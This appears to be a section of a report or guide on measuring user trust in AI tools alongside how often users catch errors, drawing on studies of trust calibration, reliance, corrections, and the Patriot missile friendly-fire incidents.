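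Other questionnaires divide trust into parts. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an eleven-item scale that separates trust in how well a system works from "human-like" trust, such as the belief that the system cares about people's well-being. The scale in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) has five parts, including technical competence, personal attachment and faith. An overall average would hide these differences, for example if a user were fond of a meal planner but doubted its competence.

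In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 trust questionnaires for automation, robots and computers, and warn that their quality varies widely. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) analysed existing scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and found two separate kinds of trust. Two questionnaires may therefore measure different things, and a score of 5.5 on one may not be comparable with 5.5 on the other. Razin and Alexander recommend short questionnaires during a task and longer ones before or after it, together with measures of behaviour.

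Behaviour can be hard to interpret too. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five behavioural signs of trust, including following recommendations, handing over tasks and how quickly people respond to alerts. Another is not trying to override the automation even when it makes mistakes, so someone who misses every error would show the most trust on that measure.

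Continued use is also ambiguous, since people may keep using a system only because their employer requires it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs record what users say next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide. If the woman with the nut allergy stops replying after the macaron recipe, the log doesn't show whether she gave up on the app or started baking.

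*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts how many of 22 studies used each measure. Sixteen measured the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Five used a trust-in-automation questionnaire, and four used another measure of perceived trust. Eight recorded how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree.

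According to the review, researchers use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably, and some call reliance "demonstrated trust". The review gives no count of how often this happens. Because it covers only studies that measure appropriate reliance, it can't show how many other researchers measure trust alone and draw conclusions about reliance.

### Trust that matches what the system can do

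*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The paper calls trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do, "overtrust" when it exceeds that, and "distrust" when it falls short.

Trusting automation too much or too little can cause problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

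Calibrated trust, like an accurate confidence score, doesn't show a user which outputs to reject. For example, a user may correctly expect 80 of a meal planner's 100 recipes to be safe without knowing which 20 are unsafe.

Lee and See's idea of functional specificity is more useful here. It means that a person trusts a system to different degrees for different functions. In the earlier example, where most of the bad recipes were for pastry, a user with specific trust would be warier of pastry than of other dishes. She would know which recipes to check, but she would still have to recognise the almond flour when she saw it.

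### Four combinations of trust and catch rate

Trust and catch rate can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | High catch rate | Low catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | She likes the planner but reads every ingredient list, and spots the almond flour | She likes the planner, skims the recipe and bakes the macarons |
| Low trust | She suspects every recipe and spots the almond flour, but may also reject safe recipes or stop using the app | She doubts the planner but doesn't know that macarons contain almonds, so she bakes them |

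High trust is dangerous when users catch few errors, because they see no reason to check and give the testers no sign that anything is wrong. A company that looked only at satisfaction would approve the product. Suppose users rate one meal planner 4.6 out of 5 for satisfaction and catch 20% of its errors, and rate another 3.9 and catch 80%. If each planner produces 20 recipes that wrongly include nuts, users would miss 16 from the first and 4 from the second.

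A satisfaction score can also count against a guardrail that works, because people dislike flat refusals even when refusing is right.

Users who report low trust but catch few errors let just as many through as trusting users with the same catch rate, but testers can at least see from the ratings that they have doubts. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics. They relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more. The paper attributes this partly to social barriers to asking an expert, which a warning about hallucinations would not remove.

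### How well trust predicts reliance

On average, people who trust automation more depend on it only slightly more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research and found a low average correlation between the two. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A company that improves its product and sees trust rise could therefore overestimate how much users' behaviour has changed.

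Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust in this system significantly predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept the system's prompts to hand over a task when their mental workload was high. The study was too small to rule out a moderate relationship between trust and use, since a simple correlation among 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

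*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in an AI, and only trust in its competence predicted people's decisions after they had talked to it. That relationship was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the opinion people already held. A questionnaire that mixes competence with warmth could therefore hide the kind of trust most closely linked to reliance.

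### What happens when people see errors

People use an AI tool less after seeing it fail, but their use may fall by less than its performance does. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The software drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Bidding more or less than the tool's use was worth to them could only hurt participants, so the bids are a reasonable measure of how much they wanted to use it.

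| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Expected reward at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell by 6 cents from the best tool to the worst, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning a large change in a system's ability produces only a small change in trust. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which took effort and might have gone wrong. The bids also measure whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they would have caught its errors.

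Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But easy errors lowered scores significantly more on a questionnaire about how well people expected AI to perform. Testers using only the questionnaire might have concluded that easy errors also reduced use more.

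Participants in that experiment saw every failure and a summary of the error rate. Users who never learn that an answer was wrong have much less evidence of how reliable the AI is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

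When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistants were no less persuasive (48%) than the always-right ones (38%). Users therefore can't be expected to correct their trust after silent failures, when their first feedback may be a harm such as an allergic reaction.

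Outside the laboratory, people report a wide range of reactions to hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open and multiple-choice questions. Among those who used chatbots, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right.

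Unchanged trust may be reasonable for people who already expected errors, and 82% of participants had heard of hallucinations. But people can't adjust their trust in response to errors they don't notice, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

The survey also shows why testers shouldn't rely on what people say about their own checking. Of the respondents, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Some who claimed to check everything also said they accepted summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Researchers asked different people different questions in the two surveys, but they didn't observe anyone checking an answer in either.

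People's reactions also depend on the type of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, categorized reactions to three kinds of error. In about 18% of reactions to hallucinations, people expressed distrust, and in 15% they expected to use AI differently. In 40% of reactions to biased answers, people treated the error as minor. People may notice an error but leave it uncorrected if they consider it minor.

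### Whether trust returns after a correction

A chatbot seems to keep more of its users' trust when it corrects its own mistake than when another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew corrected itself or participants got the correction from a web page or an "expert" chatbot.

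All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when the expert did and 4.76 when the web page did. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. But participants rated trustworthiness only at the end, so the experiment can't show how far trust had fallen in any group, or whether it had recovered.

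Higher trust after a correction could also make the next error harder to catch. One participant said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more. If a meal planner corrects 3 of its 10 errors and users come to expect a correction whenever something is wrong, they may miss the other 7. Automated alerts can cause similar errors of omission. After a successful correction, testers could plant a new error that the system doesn't correct and see whether users catch it.

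Robots that admit their mistakes also get better ratings. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people assembled puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. Participants rated it higher when it acknowledged a failure than when it continued without mentioning it. This was true even when the robot said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix any problems. A vague admission leaves the person to find the error, so better ratings don't necessarily mean faster repairs. The paper also cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that didn't respond to its failure.

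Trust may not fully return after a failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one experiment with repeated failures, none of these restored trust to its earlier level, although the failures may have been too close together. In the bathing-robot study described earlier, trust almost recovered while the mistakes continued. A return of trust is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved or that its users are safer.

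These experiments tested corrections and apologies but not fallbacks. A user who reaches a dietitian quickly after the planner fails might trust the whole service more but the planner less. Testers could check this by asking her separately how much she trusts the service and the planner before the failure, after it, and once the dietitian has helped. They could then give her another flawed recipe to see whether she checks it.

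### The Patriot missile system

Trust can also grow faster than the evidence for it. Razin and Alexander describe this happening with the Patriot, a US air-defence system that could select and engage targets automatically under human supervision. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it had been tested against aircraft in a few intercept flights, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features the tests had not included.

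The Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times, the operators had the time and the ability to examine the track, realise it was not a missile and stop the attack. Razin and Alexander say the operators didn't do so because their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information. They add that many other factors contributed.

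Success against missiles was poor evidence that the system would not fire on friendly aircraft. It hit nine missiles out of nine, but a system that fired at everything could have the same record. The limited tests with aircraft could also easily have missed a rare error. If the system misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000, a test with 500 flights would have a 95% chance of finding no mistakes, while 20,000 wartime flights would produce two mistakes on average.

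The operators might have reported great confidence on a trust questionnaire before the war, and their commanders could have taken this as good news. A recovery test would have shown the operators a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile and recorded whether they stopped the launch.

### Why testers should still measure trust

Low trust can be a sign that people will stop using a system. A laboratory catch rate can't show this if participants have to use the system. Lee and See argue that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, though trust doesn't completely determine what they do. According to Razin and Alexander, users may never trust a system that performs below a threshold of 70% to 85%, depending on the task. After a serious failure, they may refuse to use it again. If half of a hospital's nurses ignore a warning tool, it can't help those nurses'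 patients, however well the other nurses catch its mistakes.

Questions about trust can also help testers choose a remedy, because users with the same catch rate may need different help. Suppose testers ask users how many of the next 100 recipes will contain nuts, when the true number is 20. A user who says 1 and misses most of the bad recipes may need to know the real error rate. A user who says 20 and still misses most of them probably needs a better ingredient list or needs to learn that foods such as marzipan contain nuts.

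In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust won't be enough in the long run. They propose also rating how well a system responds to the people it works with, including whether it detects when someone has missed an important signal. Testers could check, for example, whether a meal planner repeats an allergy warning after the user scrolls past it. They are still developing the rating method, so it isn't yet clear whether high scores are associated with better recovery.

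### Reporting trust beside recovery

Testers should report trust alongside the catch rate, false rejections and escapes, and give separate figures with the guardrail on and off. The table builds on the earlier example of a guardrail that blocked half of the 20 recipes with nuts, adding invented figures for user trust and for safe recipes.

| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
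| Recipes with nuts that reach users | 20 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Escapes | 8 | 8 |
| Safe recipes that the guardrail blocks | 0 | 4 |
| False rejection rate | 10% (8 of 80) | 5% (4 of 76) |

With the guardrail, users' trust rises but the results are no better. Just as many recipes with nuts get through. Users reject fewer safe recipes themselves, but they still lose eight in total because the guardrail now blocks four.

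Testers should name the questionnaire and say when participants answered it. A rating given before the first error measures expectations, while one given at the end of the session also reflects any errors participants noticed. Testers should collect the final rating before the debrief, because learning about the planted errors can change people's trust. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, some participants apparently lost trust when the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination.

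Averages can also hide the most dangerous users, who trust the planner completely but miss most of its errors. Suppose half of the participants rate their trust at 7 and catch 20% of errors, while the other half rate it at 3 and catch all of them. The averages are 5 and 60%, the same as if every participant rated their trust at 5 and caught 60%. Reporting how many people fall into each of the four combinations would reveal the dangerous group.
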